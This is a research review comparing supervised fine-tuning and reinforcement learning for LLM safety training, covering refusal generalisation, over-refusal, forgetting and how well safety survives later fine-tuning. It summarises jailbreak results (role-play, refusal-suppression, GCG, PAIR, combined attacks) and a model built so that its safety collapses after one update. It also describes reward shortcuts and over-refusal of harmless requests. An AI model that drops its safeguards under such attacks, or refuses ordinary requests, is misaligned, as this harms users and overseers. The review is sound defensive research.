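The slogan comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B a first round of SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using equal compute. In their card game, the model had to combine four card values into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king were all worth 10 in training, but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets, using compass directions such as "north"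 in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

| Performance under the new rule | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text (games solved) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images (games solved) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images (correct steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

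RL also did better when only the surroundings changed. Training with RL on routes in New York raised success on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while training with SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

RL needed a suitable starting point, though. Without the first round of SFT, every RL run on the card game failed because the scorer couldn't use the base model's rambling answers. RL also failed to fix a model that SFT had overtrained. The RL runs also had help that most safety training lacks, since a checker commented on each attempt and the model could try again. With one check per game, RL's gain under the new card rule was only 0.48 percentage points, compared with 5.99 points with ten checks.

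### How much of the gap came from the data?

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The SFT models again mostly failed when the instructions changed. A model trained to answer "up" or "down" kept doing so after the prompt renamed the moves 1 to 4. With the new names still in the prompt but the answers scored by the old ones, the SFT models did about as well on Sokoban as on the training task. They could still solve the puzzle, but had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that never changed during training.

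Renaming the moves at random in every training example greatly improved performance with unfamiliar names. Adding written reasoning to the examples helped with harder puzzles, and the two changes together matched or beat RL.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found a different handicap for SFT. In a typical comparison, it trains on one correct answer per prompt, while RL samples eight. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one answer per prompt scored lower than RL. SFT roughly matched RL when it trained on about 138,000 answers, the same number RL had used, with wrong answers included. SFT on the best mixture, with 90% of the answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, did better than RL.

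Some of the SFT models' low scores probably reflect the format of their answers more than their reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per prompt scored 1.1%. Guessing would score around 10%, so the scorer probably couldn't read most of the model's answers.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) applies another proposed remedy, data filtering, to models that handle images as well as text. But both Lin and colleagues and Hou and colleagues still relied on RL. Lin and colleagues took their reasoning examples from a model they had first trained by RL on the same puzzles, and Hou and colleagues took most of the data in their best mixture from an RL-trained model. These experiments show that imitation can pass on what RL has found, but not whether imitation could have found it without RL.

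Hou and colleagues found that answers from a stronger outside model carried over less well than answers from an RL-trained version of the same model. This may have put SFT at a disadvantage in the TARS comparison, where the SFT model learned only from DeepSeek-R1's responses.

### From puzzles to refusals

For the house-breaking prompt, the argument in favour of RL has four steps:

1. SFT copies a fixed refusal. Any feature that the harmful training prompts share, including their phrasing, can become the cue for that refusal.
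2. In RL, some of the model's own answers refuse in different words, some explain the danger, and some comply.
3. The scorer rates outcomes, so safe answers become more likely whatever their wording, and training does not tie safety to one string.
4. The surest way to score well is to use what the model already represents about harm. A disguised request is still harmful, so the behaviour should carry over to it.

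The fourth step is the doubtful one, because a reward settles which answers score well but not how the model arrives at them. The reward that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, used for safety training shows the difficulty. Leaving aside its terms for format and helpfulness, it adds $r_a$ for refusing a harmful prompt, subtracts $r_a$ for refusing a harmless one, and is zero when the model answers. If a share $p$ of the training prompts is harmful, and the model refuses a share $h$ of the harmful prompts and $b$ of the harmless ones, the average reward is

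$$\bar{R} = r_a\left[p\,h - (1-p)\,b\right]$$

When every prompt is harmful ($p=1$), refusing everything earns the maximum reward, $r_a$. Kim and colleagues ran into this problem in their early TARS runs. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, refusing everything earns zero and perfect judgement earns $r_a/2$. But if every harmful training prompt contains a suspicious word and no harmless one does, a model that refuses whenever such a word appears also earns $r_a/2$, so the reward doesn't favour perfect judgement over this shortcut. To separate the two policies, the training set needs harmless prompts that look harmful and harmful prompts that look harmless.

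In the card game, an expression either equals 24 or it doesn't, so the model has no comparable shortcut. The prompt also states the new rule, so a model can succeed by reading carefully. Attackers, by contrast, choose disguises that work and don't reveal them in the prompt.

Memorisation also has different consequences in the two settings. Repeating a trained answer under a new card rule is wrong, but repeating a trained refusal is right for every harmful prompt, however unfamiliar, and wrong for harmless ones. Memorised safety could therefore result in over-refusal just as easily as in successful attacks.

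Theory doesn't yet settle whether safety learned by reinforcement reaches further than imitated refusals. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on RLHF's generalisation error, assuming that the reward model is linear and the data cover the relevant features well enough. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of training data, so four times the data would halve it. But bounds of this type normally concern new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and attackers' prompts don't come from that source.

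### Does RL only make existing refusals more frequent?

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) argues that RL adds no new abilities and only changes how often a model uses the ones it has. Safety training would then make familiar refusals more frequent without removing the ability to write harmful text, and an unfamiliar prompt could still elicit such text.

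The exact solution of the RL objective weights each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose refusals score 1, compliant answers score 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of refusing by about 22,000. A model that initially refused a prompt once in a thousand tries would end up refusing 96% of the time, but one that refused once in a million tries would end up at only 2%. Reweighting can therefore change behaviour enormously, but only if the starting model has at least a slight tendency to refuse. In practice the limit is tighter, because RL can only reinforce refusals that the model produces during training.

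Both RL and SFT leave the knowledge needed for harmful answers largely in place, so this limit on RL is not a reason to prefer SFT. SFT's advantage is that it can supply a refusal that the model would almost never have sampled.

Shida and colleagues attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with 70 harmful prompts in seven categories. One known style of attack succeeded 14.3% of the time, while a combination of styles succeeded 71.4% of the time. Those rates are exactly one and five of the seven categories, so they are less precise than the decimals suggest. The result shows that resistance to separate attack styles doesn't guarantee resistance to their combination. It doesn't show that RL caused the weakness, because OpenAI had also trained the model by other methods, including deliberative alignment, and the study had no SFT model for comparison.

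### A safety recipe on three model families

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared the methods directly on safety, using models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For SFT, they mainly used STAR-1, a set of safety examples with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. For RL, they used only STAR-1's prompts and scored the responses with a general-purpose reward model. They also tried SFT on another safety dataset, SafeChain, and a preference method on a third.

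They tested the models on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions for which another reward model scores the answers from 0 to 1, and on AIR-Bench, which measures the share of harmful requests refused across 314 kinds of risk. Higher scores mean safer models on both.

| Training | DeepSeek-derived 7B: AttaQ | DeepSeek-derived 7B: AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | Qwen3-8B: AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
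| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

RL scored highest throughout, but only modestly higher than SFT on the STAR-1 dataset. The choice of SFT data mattered much more, and fine-tuning on SafeChain made Qwen3 less safe.

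The third model, IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, has a different architecture. SFT on STAR-1 raised its AttaQ score by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the DeepSeek-derived model. RL raised Granite's score by a little over 0.05 and the DeepSeek-derived model's by 0.41, though the paper doesn't make clear whether Granite's gain is relative to the untrained model or the SFT version. Granite had started higher, but it still had room to improve, since after SFT it scored below the DeepSeek-derived model's 0.76.

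Jia and colleagues think SFT did little for Granite because the STAR-1 examples were unlike its own responses. The DeepSeek-derived model gave the least likely tokens in those examples higher probabilities than Granite did, which fits this explanation. RL avoids the mismatch because the model learns from its own responses. SFT on Granite's own safe responses could avoid it too, but the researchers didn't test this.

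Some evidence suggests that RL changed the DeepSeek-derived model more selectively than SFT did. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty about the next token at words such as "wait" and "but", where reasoning often changes course. On unsafe prompts, average uncertainty fell from 0.24 to 0.12 after SFT and to 0.09 after RL. On competition mathematics, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT but only to 3.00 after RL. The RL model kept its mathematical ability, so it can't have been refusing everything. However, the researchers didn't measure refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, so greater caution towards anything suspicious could explain part of RL's lead on AIR-Bench.

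### Rewarding safety reasoning without examples

AlphaAlign prompts the model to assess a request's safety before answering, but the training data contains no example reasoning, so the model has to learn which reasoning leads to correct refusals. Zhang and colleagues trained the model using PPO with about 3,000 harmful prompts, 3,000 ordinary ones and the small XSTest set. They used a list of refusal phrases to identify refusals and a separate reward model to encourage helpful answers to harmless prompts.

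A base model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained with the safety reward learned to recognise harmful requests early in training, and its over-refusal rate kept falling afterwards. This is consistent with RL refining the model's judgement and not just teaching it to refuse. The paper also compares the full method with two kinds of SFT on chat models.

| Starting model | Training | ASR, WildGuardTest | ASR, PAIR | ASR, GCG | Harmless questions answered |
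|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 31.6% | 67.7% | 49.0% | 88.9% |
| | SFT on refusals | 18.5% | 11.5% | 5.8% | 86.5% |
| | SFT with safety reasoning | 9.4% | 8.6% | 9.6% | 74.9% |
| | AlphaAlign | 6.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 27.1% | 44.4% | 11.0% | 96.3% |
| | SFT on refusals | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 87.3% |
| | SFT with safety reasoning | 2.5% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 89.4% |
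| | AlphaAlign | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 93.1% |

On the smaller model, RL resisted attacks clearly better than SFT. On the larger model, even plain SFT stopped nearly all of them, and RL's main advantage was that it refused fewer harmless questions. Circuit breakers did about as well as RL against these attacks on the 7B model and answered 98.9% of the harmless questions.

The attacks were also not entirely new to AlphaAlign, because about half of its harmful training prompts were requests rewritten to resemble attacks. That alone doesn't explain RL's lead, since the SFT models trained on similar rewrites and more prompts overall. But the evaluation first filtered responses with the same refusal-phrase check used in the reward and, like the TARS evaluation, ignored any harmful text in the reasoning.

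### What RL learns to refuse

Xue and colleagues examined the shortcut problem more closely. Besides the SFT runs described earlier, they trained the same uncensored Llama-3 model with PPO and a rule-based reward. They again used either ordinary prompts or harmless ones matched to the harmful set.

| | Before | SFT, ordinary prompts | RL, ordinary prompts | SFT, matched prompts | RL, matched prompts |
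|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals: school mathematics | 0% | 95.75% | 0% | 0.99% | 0% |
| Refusals: database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 2.1% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Refusals: harmless requests resembling harmful ones (OR-Bench) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 98.48% | 59.21% | 57.09% |
| ASR (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 8.22% | 7.95% | 25.33% |

With ordinary prompts, RL avoided SFT's refusals of arithmetic, but the RL model still refused nearly every harmless request in OR-Bench. The reward calculation would predict this if the model had learned to refuse whatever looks harmful, because training on ordinary prompts penalizes refusing mathematics but includes too few harmless requests that look harmful to penalize refusing those. The matched prompts reduced refusals of harmless requests for both methods, by almost the same amount on OR-Bench. RL's advantage here was that its refusals spread less widely,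 though SFT had the lower ASR with either set of prompts.

Xue and colleagues also tried prefilled SFT, which resembles Qi and colleagues' training on interrupted harmful answers. They used Llama-2, so the results can't be ranked against the other two. With ordinary prompts, prefilled SFT cut ASR under prefilling on SORRY-Bench from 47.56% to 18.22%. But the model then refused 51.18% of the mathematics problems and 99.85% of the OR-Bench requests, so training a model to recover from a harmful opening evidently doesn't teach it which requests are harmful.

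### Which kinds of shift have researchers tested?

Researchers have studied new attack styles the most. RL combined with reasoning did best in both TARS and AlphaAlign, but RL without reasoning did worse than SFT with reasoning under GCG. Nobody has yet trained matched SFT and RL models and tested both against the kind of combined attack that Shida and colleagues used.

The evidence on new topics is indirect. RL improved Qwen3-8B in almost every AIR-Bench category, whereas SFT lowered its scores in some, such as defamation. But although AIR-Bench covers many topics, Jia and colleagues did not hold any of them out of training. A cleaner experiment would remove all prompts about one topic, for example fraud, from the training data and then measure how often the model refuses requests about it.

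In its tests on new model families, *Beyond SFT* checks whether a training recipe works when developers use it to train another model. That matters to developers, but whether one trained model stays safe in new situations is a separate question.

Evidence is still most lacking for agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Shida and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b was vulnerable in 98.8% of cases when harmful tool calls arose in the middle of legitimate work, but they again had no SFT model for comparison. The closest to a controlled comparison of SFT and RL on a multi-step task is still Chu and colleagues' street navigation experiment, which did not involve harmful behavior.

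## Does reinforcement learning change the model less, and is that good for safety?

When RL and SFT bring a model to the same level on a new task, RL usually changes the model less and does less damage to its other abilities. This is good for safety if the model was already safe. It may be less helpful if RL made the model safe, because a small change might be easy to undo.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For RL they used GRPO, scoring correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. They left out the KL penalty, so nothing in the objective explicitly kept the model close to the original. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. A model trained more lightly forgets less but also learns less,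 so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached.

The RL models improved at the new task with almost no loss on other tasks, while the SFT models got worse at other tasks as they improved at the new one, most steeply in mathematics. The gap was similar for a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can and was tested on opening and closing drawers.

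To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers turned to a small network that they could train hundreds of times. It had to tell even from odd handwritten digits, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so there were many ways of being right. Forgetting meant getting worse at recognising clothes. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on inputs $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

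$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

A single curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods, while no measure of how far the weights had moved accounted for more than 58%. In the language models, it accounted for 71%.

The proposed explanation, called the "razor", is that on-policy RL tends towards the policy closest to the starting model among all those that solve the task. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this for right-or-wrong rewards, but the proof relies on assumptions about the set of possible policies that real neural networks don't generally meet. SFT can end up close to the starting model or far from it, depending on its examples. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the small network's original predictions and used those for SFT, the network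 forgot less than it did under RL.

### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a model answers a harmful prompt in one of four ways. Training could stop the model from complying without changing how often it gives each safe answer relative to the others, or it could teach the model to give the same string every time.

| | Before | Any safe answer | Fixed string only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
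| Refuses briefly | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Refuses with an explanation | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Gives the fixed string | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | | 1.20 nats | 4.61 nats |

If $p$ is the original distribution, $S$ is the set of safe answers, and $q$ is any new distribution that gives only safe answers, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = -\log p(S) + D_{\text{KL}}\left(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\right)$$

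The first term is $-\log 0.30 = 1.20$ for every perfectly safe policy. The second term is zero if the safe answers keep their proportions and $\log 30 = 3.40$ for the fixed string. RL that gives every safe answer a score of 1 pushes the model toward the middle option, because the score doesn't favor any particular refusal. SFT pushes the model toward the answers in its dataset. It would have the same target as RL if the dataset held the model's own natural refusals instead of a fixed string.

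The example is simplified. It measures the new distribution against the old one, but the forgetting result uses the opposite direction, where the distance is infinite if the new probability of compliance is exactly zero. If 1% compliance remains in both cases, along with 1% for each of the other two refusals in the fixed-string case, the distances in that direction are 2.62 and 3.73 nats, so the order is the same but the gap is smaller.

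Real scorers also rate some kinds of answer higher than others, and one that rated explanations higher would pull RL away from the middle option. RL trains on only a handful of samples at a time, so it can lose rare answers by chance, and Kirk and colleagues found that answers became less varied after RLHF. Most importantly, a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so how far training moves it on one prompt doesn't determine how its answers to other prompts change.

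### Is it the reward or the data?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, looked for the feature of RL that protects old abilities. They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. They then averaged the loss over the other tasks, which included two sets of harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the changes in percentage points were:

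| Task learned | SFT on a larger model's answers: gain | Loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain | Loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Models trained with REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that doesn't compare answers with each other as GRPO does, learned less than models trained with GRPO but forgot almost as little. The comparison between answers therefore can't be what protects old abilities. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

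Shenfeld and colleagues also ruled out the penalty on wrong answers as the reason RL causes less forgetting. A version of RL that trained only on the model's current correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A preference method that used right and wrong answers from outside models behaved like SFT. The reward still matters because it selects which answers the model learns from, but the protection against forgetting seems to come from training on the model's own answers.

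The model's own answers also have to be recent. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on correct answers that each model had written before training, and the models still forgot a lot. After training on the general knowledge task, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 with GRPO. This complicates the four-answer example, where one would aim for the middle option by keeping the model's own correct answers. Here, doing that gave a KL divergence of 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. The model probably learned the particular texts it was shown, at most five per prompt, rather than the distribution they came from. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most or all of the forgetting in the Qwen models tested.

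How much a model forgets after SFT on another model's answers also varies. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B-Base after SFT on answers from a larger Qwen3 model. Those answers were presumably closer to what Qwen3-14B-Base would have written than to what Gemma would have.

It is less clear how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. The correlation may be weak partly because they pooled tasks whose typical divergences differ a hundredfold, but even within a task, a larger divergence doesn't always mean more forgetting. On general knowledge, Qwen-2.5-1.5B's divergence was three times as large after SFT on a larger model's answers as after SFT on its own answers, yet it forgot slightly less.

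Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report that an RL model kept more of its old skills than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. The RL model also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model had relied on for the chemistry task, while the SFT model kept 52%. This result and that of Shenfeld and colleagues can both hold, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task, and because the RL run in the 2026 paper started from the SFT model.

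If the source of the answers is what matters, a method with on-policy data and no reward should also preserve abilities. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, come close to testing this on safety training itself. They give one copy of a model a written safety policy and leave the other without it. The copy without the policy answers harmful prompts, and at every token of its answer, training pulls its predictions towards those of the copy that can read the policy. No scorer is involved, and nobody has to write example answers. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

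| | ASR, average of four tests | XSTest questions answered | Ability, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| SFT on safe examples | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| GRPO with a policy-based reward | 7.5% | 82.0% | 43.6% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

SFT and GRPO made the model about equally safe, but SFT lowered its ability by almost six points, while GRPO barely lowered it. PolicyAlign preserved ability without using a reward, as the on-policy explanation predicts, and two other models showed the same pattern. However, the SFT examples came from a different model, so the comparison mixes the effect of which model wrote the answers with the effect of generating them during training. Running SFT on answers that the policy-guided copy had written in advance would have separated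 the two.

The trained model also ended up much safer than the starting model with the policy in its prompt, so PolicyAlign does more than train the policy's original effect into the weights. The guiding copy is slowly updated toward the trained model, so its guidance may improve during training.

### What happens to safety that was already there

The case for RL is clearest when a developer trains an already safe model on another task. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics or programming. The rate of harmful responses fell by 3 percentage points on average after RL and rose by 25 after SFT.

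That average makes RL look somewhat better than it should, because it includes mathematics models that had few safeguards to lose. The fairest comparison in the study starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which gave harmful responses to 9.9% of the largest set of prompts. The figure rose to 15.7% after RL, and to 27.5% and 50.3% in two SFT models that other groups built from the same model. RL therefore increased harmful responses less than SFT did, at least on this set. The training data also differed, with school mathematics for RL and worked reasoning examples for SFT.

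Cho and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for safety to survive. RL makes successful lines of reasoning more likely, so if those are no more or less safe than the others, the overall rate of safe responses stays the same. If success and safety are linked, the change in the safety rate on a prompt $x$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\chi^2\left(\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)}$$

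where $\chi^2$ is another measure of the distance between two distributions. This supports the intuition that a small change can do only limited harm. However, the bound applies to each prompt separately, so a small change on mathematics problems guarantees nothing about requests for weapons. It is also empty once $\chi^2$ reaches 1, because no rate can change by more than 100 points.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion, a closer measure of the models' values. They asked Llama-3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on these topics and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT set these stances early. When Llama-3-3B was trained on conversations in which most answers on such topics were neutral, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of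 the increase in the first tenth of training.

Further training on two popular preference datasets then changed little, whether by PPO, DPO or SimPO (a relative of DPO without a reference model). This is probably because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance and differed in style. So the researchers built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. On immigration, PPO still left Llama-3-3B's probability of support almost unchanged, whichever side the preferred answers took. DPO raised it by 0.53 when the preferred answers expressed support, which the model already leaned towards, but moved the model only partway towards opposition when they expressed opposition.

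Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and the model did drift more when the penalty was weaker. This need not conflict with the finding that GRPO preserves old abilities without a KL penalty, because the reward in that study was unrelated to those abilities, whereas Bhatia and colleagues' preference data pushed directly against the model's old stances. But PPO also hardly moved the model towards the answers it was supposed to learn, which partly explains why the old values survived. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods at equal success on the new task, so their evidence that RL changes a model selectively is stronger.

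A result from much larger models also points to SFT as the most important stage. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), researchers applied only Google's SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored much like the finished products on tests of unsafe responses, over-refusal and cheating on a programming task. The researchers caution against extending this to other model families. The result shows that Google's later stages added little on these tests, but it doesn't rule out that RL could have added more.

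### Is newly trained safety easier to undo?

All of this concerns safety that was in place before the RL began. When RL itself installs the safety, a smaller move isn't necessarily easier to reverse. In the four-answer example, one model moved 1.20 nats and the other 4.61, but if both still comply 1% of the time, the odds against compliance are 99 to 1 in each. The extra distance comes from changes in how the model words its refusals, which don't make compliance less likely.

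A model's outputs also can't show how well its safety will survive further training. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a Llama-3.2-3B model deliberately trained to behave safely only until it was updated. A single training step on harmless data undid the safe behavior, and the model remained much less safe after hundreds of steps. Two models can therefore give the same answers and have the same KL divergence from their starting point, yet react very differently to further training.

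*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that larger changes may even be less stable. It compares a trained model to a set of springs. In its theory, when new data disturbs a model, the model's fit to each earlier dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. Safety datasets are tiny compared with pretraining datasets, so the theory predicts that new data will erode safety training faster than pretraining. The paper also reports that more deeply aligned models returned faster towards their pretrained behaviour. Since RL changes the model less, a model trained with it might therefore revert more slowly. But the theory is about amounts of data and doesn't distinguish RL from SFT, and a model that loses its safety training faster may not end up less safe.

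*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that safety is fragile because it depends on a few directions in the weights where small movements change behaviour sharply, and ordinary fine-tuning can drift into them. It would be a reason for concern if RL changed only a few such directions, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL's updates were spread over as many directions as SFT's. They also found that RL appeared to leave most weights untouched only because of rounding in low-precision arithmetic.

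Holding a model too close to its starting point also makes safety training less effective. In *Safety Instincts* (2025), safety training by RL stopped 99.1% of attacks with a KL coefficient of 0.001, but only 93.6% with a coefficient of 0.01. The larger penalty preserved some of the behaviour that the training was meant to remove.

None of these studies compares how long equally safe RL and SFT models stay safe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studied how fragile safety is under harmless fine-tuning, but mainly in models aligned by SFT and DPO, and it leaves open whether other methods are more resilient. To find out, researchers would need to fine-tune models with different safety training on the same data and measure how much safety each one loses.

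## Whose safety survives later fine-tuning?

How much safety a model keeps depends on both the method that taught it safety and the method someone later uses to train it for another purpose. For example, a developer might teach refusals with DPO, and a customer might then fine-tune the model on mathematics with SFT. Studies often conflate the effects of the two methods. One finding is that a safe model loses less safety when it learns mathematics by RL than by SFT, but this concerns the later training and doesn't mean that refusals learned by RL last longer.

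### Safety installed with DPO

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared DPO with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations during text generation without changing its weights. They applied each method to three chat models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B), using the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned the models with SFT on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with no further safety training.

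They tested the models before and after this fine-tuning with harmful requests disguised in two standard ways, either by telling the model to play an amoral character or by forbidding the usual wording of a refusal. The table gives averages over the three models. Of the three steering methods, it includes only flow steering, the strongest, because the other two barely helped.

| | Role-play ASR: before | After | Refusal-wording ASR: before | After | Over-refusal, XSTest: before | After |
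|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 41.1% | 73.5% | 28.8% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% | 1.7% | 14.9% | 27.7% | 17.5% |
| Flow steering | 30.8% | 60.2% | 19.8% | 35.8% | 28.1% | 30.8% |

The DPO models had the lowest average ASR both before and after the fine-tuning. Their ASR also rose the most, by 27.1 percentage points across the two attacks. The rise was 21.5 points for the models without added safety training, though a model that starts near zero has more room to get worse.

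The rise in harmful answers varied greatly between models. Under the role-play attack, the rate for the DPO version of the 14B Qwen model went from 6.7% to 86.9%, and the rate for the 1.5B one went from 1.3% to 41.0%, but Llama's only went from 0% to 2.9%. The 14B model still gave harmful answers to just 1.0% of plainly worded requests, so testing only with such requests would have missed nearly all of the damage.

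Some of the caution the smallest model lost was excessive. DPO had raised its refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions from 47.6% to 69.2%, and the later fine-tuning lowered it to 32.4%. The fine-tuning evidently made this model more compliant in general.

A model's safety before fine-tuning also poorly predicted how much of it would last. When Guan and colleagues steered Llama at one layer, role-play attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 71.2% afterwards. When they steered it at another layer, with the same method, data and later training, the success rate started higher, at 15.3%, but fell to 9.9%.

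DPO's safety looks much more fragile in *When Safety Routing Breaks* than in the experiment by Guan and colleagues. In the former, a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 model initially gave no harmful answers, but its attack success rate was 66.96% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples and 67.88% after 5,000. In the latter, the DPO version of Llama gave harmful answers to 1.9% of plain requests after 20,000 examples. One likely reason for the difference is that Guan and colleagues added DPO to a chat model that Meta had already trained for safety, while the other study applied it to the base model. The two studies also used different test questions and training settings.

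The amount of safety data also affects how much safety survives. *LoX* (2025) used DPO to safety-train LLaMA-2-7B, then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Afterwards, ASR was 33% for the model trained on 22,500 safety examples and 15% for the one trained on 65,600. A comparison of safety training methods could therefore rank them wrongly if one method had more safety data.

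A developer can also compensate for lost safety without retraining the model. Guan and colleagues ran each finished answer through a larger model and used a simple classifier on the larger model's internal activations to flag harmful answers. Replacing the flagged answers with refusals cut the fine-tuned 14B model's average ASR from 50.0% to 4.2% and raised its over-refusal only from 10.8% to 12.4%. The researchers didn't test attacks designed to evade the classifier.

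### Safety installed with online RL

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety learned through GRPO survives later fine-tuning. They trained four Qwen2.5 models (3 to 32 billion parameters) and a Mistral model on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned them on GSM8K with SFT, using a range of learning rates and other settings.

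All the models lost safety, and they lost more as their KL divergence from the safety-trained version grew. Their helpfulness also fell, and nearly collapsed at a divergence of around 0.3 nats per token. Models safety-trained with online RL can therefore still lose safety during later SFT. The study didn't include models safety-trained with SFT or DPO, so it can't show whether those would have lost more.

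Larger models lost less safety at a given divergence. This seems to conflict with Guan and colleagues' results, in which the 14B Qwen model lost far more resistance to role-play than the 1.5B one. But they used disguised requests and compared models after the same amount of training rather than at the same divergence. A larger model may retain more of its refusals of undisguised requests and still become more willing to role-play.

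### Training for the worst nearby model

Sabbaghi and colleagues also changed GRPO to make its results last longer. Ordinary GRPO maximises the model's current average score. Their version, called FRPO (Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization), maximises the score that would remain after the most damaging change within a fixed KL distance:

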